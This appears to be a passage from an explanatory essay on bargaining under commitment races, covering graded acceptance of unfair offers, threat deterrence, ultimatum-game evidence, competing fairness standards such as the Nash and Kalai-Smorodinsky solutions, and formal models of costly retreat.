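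Graded acceptance does better than a plain demand on the timing test but does not fully pass it. If B sticks to its rule, A has no reason to rush to lock in 60, because B responds to a locked-in demand as it would to any other. B still benefits if A learns of the rule before making a demand, because A's best response is then to offer 50. If B first learns that A has locked in 60, B does best to abandon its rule and take 40. Committing early is therefore worth 10 units to B, compared with 20 for a party that plans to demand 60.

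### Giving each side what the other considers fair

A random refusal wastes more than necessary because it destroys B's 40 units along with A's 60. If B could instead accept the 40 and destroy slightly more than 10 of A's 60, A would have the same reason to make a fair offer.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested giving each party what the other considers fair for it. If A thinks a 60-40 split is fair and B thinks 50-50 is fair, A gets 50, B gets 40, and 10 units go unused. Two parties who each claim 60 get 40 each instead of nothing. When the claims add up to more than 100, the parties' combined loss equals the excess.

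Under this rule, a party's own standard has no effect on its own payoff, so exaggerating doesn't directly help it, but doesn't hurt it either. A could declare that B's fair share is only 10, out of spite or as a threat, and would still get 50. Another commenter argued that a rule that leaves the other side indifferent encourages it to be as harsh as possible, and that even a tiny penalty would fix the problem.

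Suppose, for example, that each party reduces what it allows the other by 0.1 units for every unit by which its own payoff falls short of its claim. Let a and b be the payoffs of A, who claims 60, and B, who claims 50. Then

a = 50 − 0.1 × (50 − b) and b = 40 − 0.1 × (60 − a),

which gives A 48.9 and B 38.9. If A raised its claim to 70, it would get 47.8. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the result approaches 50 and 40.

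The parties could also bargain over the unused units. Both would gain by agreeing to move their standards closer together, but as the first commenter conceded, either could use threats in that negotiation.

### Proving that acceptable outcomes exist

With more complicated standards, it isn't obvious that any outcome will be acceptable to everyone. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, generalises Yudkowsky's rule and proves that such an outcome always exists under certain conditions. In his model, each player assigns probabilities to a finite list of actions. Each player also has a fair set, which contains every outcome in which it doesn't consider itself exploited, and can include outcomes in which it exploits others. The procedure picks an outcome that is Pareto optimal among those in every player's fair set, meaning that none of the others is a Pareto improvement on it.

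Garrabrant places conditions on the fair sets to ensure that they overlap. Whatever the other players do, each player must have at least one acceptable response, one under which it doesn't consider itself exploited. In the division of 100, a party can always respond to a greedy demand by demanding everything, which leaves the other with nothing. Any mixture of two acceptable responses must also be acceptable, and the acceptable responses must vary continuously, in a technical sense, with what the others do.

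The proof goes as follows:

1. For each player, take the function that gives its acceptable responses to any outcome.
2. Combine these functions into one. An outcome is a fixed point of the combined function if every player's part in it is an acceptable response to that same outcome. The fixed points are therefore exactly the outcomes that lie in every fair set.
3. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that a function with these properties has at least one fixed point. The set of fixed points is also compact, which here means closed and bounded.
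4. A continuous payoff function reaches a maximum on a compact set. Keep the fixed points that are best for the first player, then those among them that are best for the second, and so on. Any outcome left at the end is Pareto optimal within the overlap.

Garrabrant illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players cooperate with probabilities p and q and get payoffs of 2q − p and 2p − q. If each feels exploited whenever the other gets more, the overlap consists of the outcomes where p = q. The best of these is full cooperation, which gives each player a payoff of 1.

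In a second example, each player thinks it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. For every unit its own payoff falls short of 1.1, it requires the other's payoff to fall 0.1 units below 0.8. If both get u, then u = 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − u), so u is about 0.77. Both players get almost a quarter less than they would from full cooperation, but far more than the 0 they would get from mutual defection.

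The theorem doesn't guarantee a good outcome or even a unique one. In Garrabrant's example, one player always cooperates and considers any outcome fair as long as it cooperates. Its opponent objects only to getting less than the other player. Every outcome in the overlap, from mutual cooperation to complete exploitation of the cooperator, is then Pareto optimal, and the procedure doesn't determine which one occurs.

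A follow-up, *Cooperative Oracles: Stratified Pareto Optima and Almost Stratified Pareto Optima*, points out another weakness. If a third player has no actions to choose from but gains whatever the other two lose, every outcome is Pareto optimal, so the procedure could select mutual defection merely because that player prefers it. The follow-up redefines optimality to deal with such players.

The proof also takes the fair sets as given and doesn't show that players benefit from reporting them honestly. According to *Cooperative Oracles: Introduction*, the approach is attractive because it turns fair division from a problem for the group into one for each player, who only has to specify what it will accept.

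### Giving in to threats without rewarding them

The reasoning behind graded acceptance also applies to threats. A party can give in just rarely enough that others don't expect to gain by threatening it. This attracts fewer threats than always giving in, and it avoids some of the harm the party would suffer from carried-out threats if it never gave in.

In a game of Chicken, suppose each driver gets −100 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 5. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver an average of 2. If one driver instead commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability p, the committed driver expects 5p − 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 2 if p is below 102/105, or about 0.971. If the second driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85 and would have done better to accept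 the coin toss. The second driver averages about −4, compared with −100 for never swerving and −1 for always swerving.

More generally, suppose a threatener gets S if it makes no threat, gains G if the victim gives in, and loses C if it has to carry out the threat. Making the threat leaves it worse off on average if the victim gives in with probability below (S + C)/(G + C). In Chicken this limit is high because a crash is terrible for the threatener too. The limit is lower for a blackmailer who demands 30 units, would otherwise get nothing, and would lose 10 by carrying out the threat. To deter this blackmailer, the victim must give in less than 25% of the time. If the blackmailer would lose only 1 by carrying out the threat, the limit falls to about 3%, which is close to always refusing.

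The formula doesn't apply when the other side would gain by carrying out its warning. A bank that repossesses a house after missed mortgage payments is recovering its money, so a borrower who ignores the warning gives the bank no reason to stop. A victim who knows nothing about the other side's payoffs can't calculate a safe rate of giving in. The cautious policy is then to refuse, or to give in so rarely that the other side almost certainly wouldn't gain by making the threat.

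If agents refuse unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness, threats and rushed demands would arguably be rare among capable agents, since anyone who understood the victim's policy would expect to lose by threatening the victim. This argument assumes that the threatener adapts to the victim. A threatener might instead make its demands regardless of the victim's policy and wait for victims to adapt, a case covered in a later section.

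### What graded acceptance requires

A has to believe that B will refuse if the random draw goes against A's offer, even though B would then prefer 40 to nothing. So the draw must bind B the way a penalty binds a party to a plain demand.

Both sides must also trust the randomising device. If B controls it, A may suspect B of lying about the draw to hold out for more. To avoid this, each party can put a number from 0 to 99 in a sealed envelope. They open the envelopes together, add the numbers, and keep only the last two digits. B accepts an offer of 40 if the result is below 83, so a demand for 60 gives A 49.8 on average. Neither side can steer the result as long as the other picks its number at random. A public record of B's past responses could partly replace such a device if B faces similar offers often enough.

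The draw also has to be final. If A can repeat its offer after a refusal, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 35/36, so demanding 60 is worth 58.3 on average. Yudkowsky warns of a similar loophole in trade. Selling a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalise the buyer if the shop next door will sell the other half on the same terms. A party has to consider the other side's costs and alternatives when working out whether that side gains from an unfair offer.

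The responder also has to know the size of the pie. Suppose there are 100 units, but A tells B there are 80 and offers 40. If B believes A, it always accepts the offer as an even split, and A keeps 60. If B instead overestimates the pie, it sometimes rejects fair offers. For example, if B thinks there are 120 units and A offers 50, B thinks A would keep 70 when a fair share is 60. B then accepts with probability just under 60/70, so an even split of the real 100 units fails about 14% of the time. Parties who can't verify the size of the pie therefore lose some of the formula's protection, even if they agree about what is fair.

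### How people respond to unfair offers

Economists have studied this situation since the 1980s in the ultimatum game, in which one person proposes how to split a sum of money and another accepts or refuses. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) combined 75 results from 37 papers. On average, proposers offered 40.4% of the money and responders refused 16.2% of offers. This refusal rate covers offers of every size, so it is weak evidence for the formula, even though it is close to the 16.7% at which a responder using the formula with F = 50 would refuse an offer of 40.

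People often refuse offers at much higher rates than the formula requires. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, most responders reject offers of 20% or less, whereas the formula requires them to refuse a 20% offer just over 37.5% of the time. A brain-imaging study, *Lower dorsal striatum activation in association with neuroticism*, recorded the refusal rates in the table below. The last column shows what proposers would earn on average, per 100 units, if responders refused at those rates.

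| Share offered | Refusals in the study | Refusals needed under the formula | Proposer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.1% | 0% | 47 |
| 30 | 56.7% | just over 28.6% | 30 |
| 20 | 75.8% | just over 37.5% | 19 |
| 10 | 88.1% | just over 44.4% | 11 |

A proposer who made greedy offers to these responders would lose heavily, and would lose more the greedier the offers were. But refusal rates vary widely between studies. In *The impact of unfairness experience on cooperative behavior*, people refused only 42% of extremely unfair offers and 13% of moderately unfair ones.

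People seem to care whether a refusal costs the proposer anything. In *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers*, participants refused 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game but only 6.5% when the proposer kept the money anyway. This fits a policy of making unfair offers unprofitable, but it also fits a simple dislike of ending up with less than the proposer.

Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders refused less often when their share was larger, but also when the total was larger, whereas the formula depends only on how the money is divided. They also found that refusal rates were about 13 percentage points higher in experiments where responders stated in advance the lowest offer they would accept, instead of reacting to an actual offer. *The dynamics of responder behavior in ultimatum games* (Cooper and Dutcher, 2011) uses data from seven papers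 and finds that responders who had played more rounds were more likely to accept high offers and to refuse low ones.

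## When the two sides disagree about what is fair

The acceptance formula protects whatever number B uses as its fair share, F. If B sets F at 50, an opponent who takes B's rule as given offers 50. If B sets F at 90, the same opponent offers 90, because any lower offer would leave it with less than 10 on average. B can therefore gain by adopting a more demanding fairness standard. If both parties do this, they compete to commit to standards instead of demands, and each rejects the other's offers as unfair.

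Honest parties can also end up with different standards of fairness. An even split is the obvious choice when two parties have equal claims to 100 units and value them equally. But if they value the units differently, several respectable standards lead to different splits.

### Two standards for one bargain

Suppose A and B have to divide some farmland and some fishing rights. The land is worth 60 to A and 20 to B, and the fishing rights are worth 40 to A and 80 to B. They can split either asset in any proportion, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. If B gets everything, the payoffs are (0, 100), with A's payoff listed first. If A gets the land and B gets the fishing rights, the payoffs are (60, 80). If A gets everything, they are (100, 0). The straight lines joining these three points form the frontier, where neither party can gain unless the other loses.

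A bargaining solution is a rule that picks one outcome for every problem of this kind. The mathematician John Nash's 1950 solution picks the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over a breakdown. Let u be A's payoff. Between (0, 100) and (60, 80), B's payoff is 100 − u/3, and the product u × (100 − u/3) rises until u reaches 60. Between (60, 80) and (100, 0), B's payoff is 200 − 2u, and the product u × (200 − 2u) falls as u increases. The Nash solution is therefore (60, 80), with a product of 4,800.

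Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975. It starts from the most that each party could get without leaving the other worse off than in a breakdown, which here is 100 for each. It then gives each party the same fraction of its maximum, as large as possible. Setting u = 200 − 2u gives about 66.7 each, so A gets the land and a sixth of the fishing rights.

Both solutions are efficient, treat the parties symmetrically and don't depend on the units in which each party's payoffs are measured. They disagree about what should happen when the available outcomes change:

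- **Losing options.** If A turned out to have no use for fishing rights, the outcomes that gave A more than 60 would disappear, but (60, 80) would remain. The Nash solution would stay there, on the principle that losing options nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would move to (50, 83.3), because A's maximum would fall from 100 to 60.
- **Gaining options.** Take a different frontier, running from (0, 100) through (75, 75) to (100, 0). Nash picks (75, 75). New opportunities then replace it with a straight line from (0, 100) to (100, 70). B can now get more than before at every positive payoff for A, yet the Nash solution cuts B's payoff from 75 to 70. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution raises it to 76.9.

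No solution with the shared properties can satisfy both principles in general. In the dispute over land and fishing rights, A can therefore defend 66.7 and B can defend 80, both in good faith.

### What the disagreement costs

No outcome gives A 66.7 and B 80, so if both insist, the result is a breakdown. Under the milder rule from the previous section, each party gets only what the other's standard allows it.

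| How they settle | A | B | What happens to the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 60 | 80 | A takes the land, B the fishing rights |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution | 66.7 | 66.7 | A also takes a sixth of the fishing rights |
| Each gets what the other's standard allows | 60 | 66.7 | A sixth of the fishing rights goes unused |
| Each insists on its own standard | 0 | 0 | Breakdown |

The unused fishing rights would be worth 13.3 to B or 6.7 to A. That is a modest price for avoiding a breakdown.

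Under the milder rule, exaggerating can help A only if B adjusts its standard in response. In the earlier division of 100 units, B might start from an even split but move its standard a quarter of the way towards whatever A announces. If A announces that 60 is fair for itself, B's standard now allows A 52.5. If A announces 90, B allows A 60, while A allows B only 10. Compared with an even split, A gains 10 by exaggerating and B loses 40. A can do this only if its announcement reaches B before B settles on a standard, so each party again has a reason to go first.

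A can gain by exaggerating what is fair even if few parties adapt to its standard. Suppose 1 in 10 of the parties A might meet adopt any standard A announces, and the rest hold to an even split. If A announces 60, it gets 60 from the adaptable parties and 50 from the others, an average of 51. The small penalty considered in the previous section reduced A's payoff to 48.9 when it claimed 60 against a party that held to 50. With that penalty, A averages exactly 50, so it gains by exaggerating once more than 1 in 10 parties adapt.

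A party that never revises its standard risks relying on mistaken facts. If A did more of the work than B realised, B should take that into account. B can do so safely by responding to evidence that A could not easily fake, such as records of hours worked, and ignoring the mere fact that A claims more.

### Can a policy resist pressure on its standard?

In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post on commitment races, Yudkowsky argued that only foolish agents would get into one. He would respond to an unfair demand with graded acceptance, and the other side can't change this by committing earlier.

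The researcher Martín Soto objected that an opponent could use the same method on Yudkowsky, checking which fairness standard he uses and punishing him according to how far it is from the opponent's own. Suppose A considers a 60-40 split in its own favor fair. For every unit above 40 that B's standard awards to B, A lowers its chance of agreeing to B's terms by 2.5 percentage points. If B holds to an even split, A agrees 75% of the time and each party averages 37.5. If B adopts A's standard, B gets 40 for certain, so a best responder in B's place would adopt it.

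Soto concluded that each party must choose whether to shape the other's policy or adapt to it, and that the right choice depends on what the other party is doing. He doubted that all highly capable agents would make compatible choices, because their choices would depend on their early beliefs.

Yudkowsky replied that capable agents wouldn't play a game in which whoever reasons at the higher level takes $9 out of $10. They would adopt policies that give opponents no reason to try to outdo them. If an opponent tried anyway, he would refuse every offer below $9, whatever level of reasoning the opponent used. Even if B only kept its standard, A's attempt to punish it would cut A's own average from 50 to 37.5.

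Soto accepted that an agent could behave this way but asked why most would. In his view, the principle that a policy should not reward such manoeuvres is itself a fairness norm, about policies rather than divisions. Other agents need not share it. An agent that expects most others to predict its behaviour and adapt to it has a reason to be stubborn. Refusing a stubborn opponent's offer of $1 also costs the refuser that dollar.

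DiGiovanni raised a similar objection to Kokotajlo, who had suggested giving agents a near-absolute rule against being exploited. Hawkish agents, which make high demands and accept the risk of a breakdown, can reason the same way, conclude that they would lose bargaining power by compromising, and adopt an equally firm rule against it. Kokotajlo answered that nobody can exploit an agent that never gives in, because exploitation means that the exploiter gains. He granted that such an agent can still suffer from a breakdown. DiGiovanni agreed, and added that the hawk's demand might have been a sensible bet when the hawk committed to it.

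Yudkowsky's argument assumes that opponents know the policy they face and choose their best response to it, while Soto's assumes that enough of the parties one might meet adapt their standards. In the example above, A gets 60 from each party that adapts and 37.5 from each one that doesn't, compared with 50 from everyone if A accepts an even split. A therefore does better on average by punishing other standards only if more than 5/9 of the others adapt.

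The bar is much lower for a hawk that demands 60 but doesn't punish anyone for their standard. Suppose some parties give in, and the rest use graded acceptance and agree 82% of the time, giving the hawk an average of 49.2 from them. Leaving aside the risk of meeting other hawks, the hawk gains from the demand if only about 7% of parties give in. If the rest refused outright, it would gain only if more than 83% gave in. The leniency that protects honest parties from damaging breakdowns therefore also makes hawkish demands less risky.

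Nobody knows what share of future agents would give in. DiGiovanni argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that we have no strong reason to expect advanced AI systems to reason about bargaining similarly enough to agree on fair demands. Agents with extreme preferences or beliefs might also think conflict is worth risking. Soto writes in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that he has found no convincing argument that notions of fairness will converge.

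The two sides disagree less about the likely outcome. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but objects to how confidently others assume this. Kokotajlo is more optimistic, partly because real agents would probably inherit defences against exploitation from evolution, culture or training, and bullies gain less when many others have such defences. DiGiovanni would still add fallbacks that need no agreed standard of fairness. A later section covers these fallbacks, along with experiments on learning agents trained on different norms.

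### Bargaining over the standard

*The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) defines a game in which the parties bargain over which bargaining solution to use. Each party names one. If the two solutions pick different outcomes, the game discards every outcome that gives either party more than its own solution awarded it. It then applies both solutions to the remaining outcomes and repeats the process.

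In the dispute over land and fishing rights, A names Kalai-Smorodinsky and B names Nash:

1. A's solution awards A 66.7 and B's solution awards B 80. The game discards all outcomes that give A more than 66.7 or B more than 80.
2. A's maximum is now 66.7 and B's is 80. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of these amounts, which works out at (62.5, 75). The Nash solution is still (60, 80).
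3. The game discards all outcomes that give A more than 62.5. A's next award is 61.0, then 60.4, and so on towards 60. B's award stays at 80.

A ends up with what it would have got by naming the Nash solution at the start, because removing other options doesn't change the Nash solution, while every round of discarding lowers the maximum on which A's award depends.

Van Damme proved that the Nash solution is the only one that is an equilibrium choice in every bargaining problem. His game allows only solutions that are efficient, symmetric, independent of units and favourable to a party whose opponent becomes more averse to risk. The symmetry condition rules out a solution that gives everything to the party naming it. *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (Trockel, 2002) removes these restrictions with a game that allows every solution and any number of players,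 and still leads to the Nash solution.

Other games lead to different solutions. According to *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003), a variant Chun proposed in 1988 makes Kalai-Smorodinsky the only solution with the property van Damme proved for Nash. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* modifies Chun's game so that it leads to the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties equal gains. A would therefore propose Chun's game and B would propose van Damme's, so they would still disagree, but about procedures instead of divisions.

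The procedures can also end in inefficient outcomes. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's sometimes does, and proposed a modified version. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, avoid this by improving the disagreement point at each step until it reaches the efficient frontier.

For example, the parties could treat (60, 66.7), the minimum that both standards grant, as what they get if they fail to agree on the rest. Only a sixth of the fishing rights would then be in dispute. The frontier is a straight line over that range, so the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would both split the remaining rights evenly, giving (63.3, 73.3).

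That recovers everything the milder rule wasted, but it rewards exaggeration. If A had claimed that (80, 40) was fair, the guaranteed minimum would have been (60, 40), and an even split of the rest would have given A 70 and B 60. B would have the same reason to exaggerate. The fishing rights left unused under the milder rule therefore help keep claims honest, much as B's random refusals do under graded acceptance.

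Seemingly minor features of a negotiation can also determine which standard prevails. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, studied a procedure in which players can revise their claims or make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It leads to the Nash solution if players can't revise their claims, and to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution if they can revise them fully.

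In *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, Tatur (2024) asked which norm a society could sustain most easily if its members could impose other outcomes at a cost. The answer is the Nash solution, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, an equal split of money or another norm, depending on how members are assumed to be able to impose those outcomes. A party that wants a particular standard therefore has reason to influence the procedure before the other side notices that the standard depends on it.

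### Shared principles and focal points

Instead of designing a procedure, the parties could look for a principle they both already accept. Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* starts from a weak test of justice called Suppes-Sen dominance. One outcome beats another if it is better for both parties, or would be if they swapped payoffs. Mariotti shows that this test leads to the Nash solution if the choice also doesn't depend on the units used to measure each party's payoffs.

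In the example, reducing all of B's payoffs by 15% through a change of units makes the Kalai-Smorodinsky outcome (66.7, 56.7) and the Nash outcome (60, 68). Swapping the payoffs in the Nash outcome gives (68, 60), which is better for both parties than (66.7, 56.7), so Kalai-Smorodinsky fails the test. No outcome can beat Nash's in this way, because it would need a larger product of the two payoffs. The Nash outcome already has the largest product, and neither swapping payoffs nor changing units alters that.

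A can object that swapping payoffs only makes sense if one unit means the same to both parties, whereas changing B's units at will assumes that it doesn't. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) offers a common scale for two parties choosing a policy together. In its example, two Roman consuls face a randomly chosen default if they can't agree. A policy's score for each consul is the probability that the random default would be worse for that consul. If ten defaults are equally likely and a policy is better than seven of them for one consul and four for the other, it scores 0.7 and 0.4. The parties could still argue over which defaults to include.

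Two parties might also settle on a standard because it stands out to both of them, which makes it a focal point. An even split of 100 identical units is a good candidate. With the land and fishing rights, however, several options stand out. Each party could take the asset it values more, which gives (60, 80). They could aim for equal payoffs (66.7, 66.7), or cut both assets in half, which gives each only 50. DiGiovanni replied to Yudkowsky that parties in unequal positions can face several focal points that all look fair.

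### Self-serving judgements of fairness

People tend to think the standard that favours them is the most obvious one, even when they are trying to be impartial. *Self-Serving Assessments of Fairness and Pretrial Bargaining* (Loewenstein, Issacharoff, Camerer and Babcock, 1993) tested this with a lawsuit, based on a real case in Texas, in which an injured motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000. The researchers assigned participants to play the plaintiff or the defendant and gave both sides the same case materials.

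Before negotiating, participants privately guessed how much a judge had awarded the plaintiff, and earned a cash bonus if they were within $5,000. They also wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement. Each pair then had 30 minutes to agree, and both sides paid legal costs that grew with every five minutes of delay. If they failed to settle, the judge's award determined the payment.

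On average, plaintiffs guessed that the judge would award $14,527 more than defendants did, although both had a financial reason to be accurate. Plaintiffs' figures for a fair settlement were $17,709 higher on average. Pairs who disagreed more about the judge's award were less likely to settle. If two parties dividing 100 units disagreed about fairness to the same degree, giving each only the share the other considered fair would waste almost 18 units.

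Those results don't show that the bias caused the failures, because stubborn people might both judge the case more selfishly and bargain harder. Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, therefore told some participants which side they were on before they read the case and others only afterwards.

| | Learned role before reading | Learned role after reading |
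|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' guesses of the award | $18,555 | $6,936 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 28% | 6% |

Both groups knew their roles when they negotiated, so they had the same reason to bargain hard. The difference came from how they had read the evidence. In a later experiment, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) asked participants who already knew their roles to list the weaknesses of their own case, and failures to settle fell from 35% to 4%. The experiments used small sums and none tested software agents, but they suggest that a designer should study the facts and write down a standard before learning which side it will favour.

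### Choosing a standard before anyone knows their position

Not knowing which position they will be in can also change which solution the parties prefer. If A and B each had an equal chance of ending up in either position in the dispute over land and fishing rights, both would choose the Nash solution, because it would give each an average of (60 + 80)/2 = 70, compared with 66.7 under Kalai-Smorodinsky.

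This agreement depends on a common scale for the two positions. Suppose one unit of payoff in B's position is worth a quarter as much as one in A's. The Nash solution then averages 40, Kalai-Smorodinsky 41.7, and giving everything to the party in A's position 50. The parties would also have to agree on the scale, which is easier if the payoffs are sums of money.

The parties must also be truly ignorant of which position they will be in. If a party already expects to be in A's position, the fact that it would have accepted the Nash solution behind a veil of ignorance gives it no reason to accept it now. And if each designer chooses a standard alone, they can still sincerely choose different ones. Early commitment helps most here when both sides choose a standard together, before either expects to be in a particular position.

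## Deciding how costly it should be to back down

Two parties can choose a fairness standard together only if they are in contact before either commits. A designer acting alone might try a simpler fix, keeping the demand for 60 but adding an exception: "I demand 60 unless you have already committed to an incompatible demand."

### Why a promise to yield fails on its own

Two parties can both use this commitment without clashing if each checks what the other has done before they bargain. Each then finds an incompatible demand and drops its own, and they split the units evenly.

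This conditional commitment fails the exploitation test, however. If B knows that A will drop its demand, B can lock in an unconditional demand for 60, or even 99, and get it. DiGiovanni makes this point in a footnote to the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. Two AIs able to make this commitment might still reject it, because each would expect the other to respond with high demands. Each would then keep its unconditional demand, and they would clash as before.

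A could limit the damage by yielding only to demands of 60 or less. B's best response is then to commit to demanding exactly 60. A's commitment therefore works no better than a plain demand for 40 against anyone who knows its terms.

Penalizing retreat is a compromise between letting a party yield freely and never letting it yield. The penalty is what a party loses by accepting less than it committed to demand. As in the house sale, a fixed penalty binds only if it exceeds what the party would gain by retreating. The parties bargain differently if a party doesn't know in advance how large its penalty will be, or if the penalty grows with the size of the retreat.

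### When nobody knows the cost in advance

*Commitment Tactics* (2009) includes Schelling's example of union officials, who sometimes stir up their members before a wage negotiation. The officials then risk the members' anger if they settle for less. They can't be sure how angry the members will be until the negotiation is under way.

In 1982 Crawford built the first formal model of this kind of commitment. Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, describes it and studies a slightly simpler version. Both parties announce demands at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each party learns its own cost of backing down but not the other's, then either sticks to its demand or accepts what the other's demand leaves. Suppose this cost is zero with probability 1 − q and otherwise more than 100 units, which makes backing down never worthwhile. If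 both back down, they split the 100 units evenly.

With q = 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which both parties demand 60. A party that can retreat freely does so, and a party that cannot sticks to its demand. The odds are the same as in the original division of 100, where each party locked in 60 with probability 1/5. Sticking and retreating therefore each yield 48 on average, and 4% of the time neither party can retreat and both get nothing.

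Neither party gains by asking for more than 60, because the other would then hold to its own demand even if it could back down freely. The party asking for more would get 40 if it could back down freely and nothing otherwise, an average of 32.

The parties also can't avoid the risk by both demanding 50, because A would gain by asking for 65 instead. B would do better to give way whenever it could do so freely, so A could stick to its demand and average 65 × 0.8 = 52. Dutta proves that if q is below 1/2, every equilibrium carries some risk of breakdown. For any q between 0 and 1, there is also an equilibrium in which breakdown occurs with probability q², so rational parties can reach an impasse even when both know the odds.

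### When greed makes retreat easier

Crawford's assumption that backing down is either free or ruinous matters a great deal. Dutta also considers costs anywhere in between, and lets both parties learn both costs almost exactly before they decide whether to back down. If both face the same cost, negotiations don't break down in any equilibrium.

Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A demands 70, B demands 55, and retreating costs either party 35. If A retreats, it gets 45, a net gain of 10 after the cost. If B retreats, it gets 30, a net loss of 5. B therefore holds firm and A retreats. The party with the higher demand has more to gain by retreating, because its opponent's lower demand leaves it more. Each party would therefore like to make the lower of two incompatible demands, which removes the reason to make incompatible demands at all.

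If the two sides' costs of backing down are independent, Dutta's result requires them to be fairly high. Each cost must be at least as likely to exceed any given threshold as a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 100. Under this condition, an even split is an equilibrium, and no equilibrium involves a breakdown.

Dutta argues that what each side would lose by backing down often becomes public after the demands are made but before either side gives way. In India, for example, the activist Anna Hazare and the government made incompatible demands over an anti-corruption bill. Nobody knew beforehand which side the public would support. Rallies and opinion polls then showed that Hazare would lose far more credibility by retreating than the government would, and the government backed down.

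### Commitments that hold only some of the time

In Crawford's model, a party chooses whether to stick to its commitment. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) instead assumes that an attempt to commit succeeds or fails by chance. A party can make an attempt at a small cost or wait and respond to the other side. If attempts never fail, three outcomes remain after the parties repeatedly rule out strategies that are always worse than another. One party gets everything in two of them, and the third has a high probability of conflict.

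In the division of 100, suppose an attempt to lock in a demand costs 1 unit. If each party locks in a demand for everything with probability 0.98, an attempt yields 0.02 × 100 − 1 = 1 on average, the same as waiting, which yields 0.02 × 50 = 1. Both parties lock in about 96% of the time, and then they get none of the 100.

An unreliable commitment isn't necessarily safer. If attempts can fail, Ellingsen and Miettinen find that only one outcome remains, in which both parties try to commit to the whole 100. Suppose attempts succeed 90% of the time and B knows that A will try. If B waits, it gets 50 when A's attempt fails and nothing otherwise, an average of 5. If B also tries, it averages 9.5 before paying for the attempt. The small chance that A's attempt will fail gives B a reason to try, which it didn't have when A's commitment was certain to hold.

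The table shows what happens if two parties make commitments that each hold independently with probability q. A party whose commitment fails takes what the other leaves, and they split evenly if both fail. The chance of breakdown is q², and each party averages 50 × (1 − q²) units. These figures are the same whether both demand 60 or both demand 100, because the size of the demand affects only how they divide the units when only one commitment holds. The last column gives the demands in Dutta's equilibrium.

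| Chance that each commitment holds | Chance of breakdown | Each party's average | Demand in Dutta's equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 49.5 | 55 |
| 0.2 | 4% | 48 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 37.5 | 75 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 18 | 90 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 9.5 | 95 |

A designer could choose a low q, for example by using a random draw to determine whether a demand for 60 binds. With q = 0.2, negotiations between two parties making such demands break down only 4% of the time. But an opponent who locks in a demand for 100 gets everything whenever the draw releases the other party. That opponent would average 80 units, compared with 48 from staying flexible.

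A demand for 100 is unprofitable only if q is at least 5/9. At 5/9, two copies of the design fail to agree 31% of the time and average under 35 units each. Graded acceptance does better because its chance of refusal rises with the size of the demand. It refuses a 60-40 split only slightly more than 1/6 of the time.

The chance of breakdown also depends on how the two draws are related. If one draw decides whether both commitments bind, the chance of breakdown at q = 0.2 rises from 4% to 20%. If a coin toss instead decides which party's commitment binds, two demands for 60 never clash, and each party averages 50. The parties would have to agree on the toss. They would also have to agree on a maximum demand, because the loser has to take whatever the winner leaves.

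Commitments can also lapse over time. *Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that decay at random, after which a party can make a new one. The parties begin with incompatible demands and wait until one commitment decays, so the clash delays agreement instead of permanently preventing it. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual terms. This is plausibly because a party whose commitment has lapsed can wait for the other's to lapse too, which limits how much the still-committed party can demand.

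### Paying for every unit conceded

Muthoo (1996), in *A bargaining model based on the commitment tactic*, assumes that both parties know the costs of backing down from the start, and that the cost rises the further a party backs down. In the simplest case, party A loses kA units for every unit by which its share falls short of its demand, and party B loses kB. If their demands are incompatible, they settle on the Nash bargaining solution, the division that maximizes the product of their payoffs after subtracting these costs.

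To find the equilibrium, let A's share be a out of 100:

1. In equilibrium the demands add up to exactly 100, so nobody pays a penalty. A's payoff is a and B's is 100 − a.
2. Suppose the parties ask for slightly more than this and have to settle. Moving one unit from B to A raises A's payoff by 1 + kA, the unit itself plus the penalty A avoids. It lowers B's payoff by 1 + kB.
3. The move increases the product of the payoffs if (1 + kA) × (100 − a) is greater than (1 + kB) × a. In that case, A could gain by demanding a little more. If it is smaller, B could.
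4. Neither can gain only if the two are equal, which gives A a fraction (1 + kA)/(2 + kA + kB) of the total.

If neither side faces a penalty for backing down, they split the units evenly. If kA = 1 and kB = 0, A gets 66.7 of the 100 units. If A demanded 80 instead, it would settle for 70 and lose 10 as a penalty, leaving it with 60. If A demanded only 60, it would get 60. A therefore does best by demanding 66.7.

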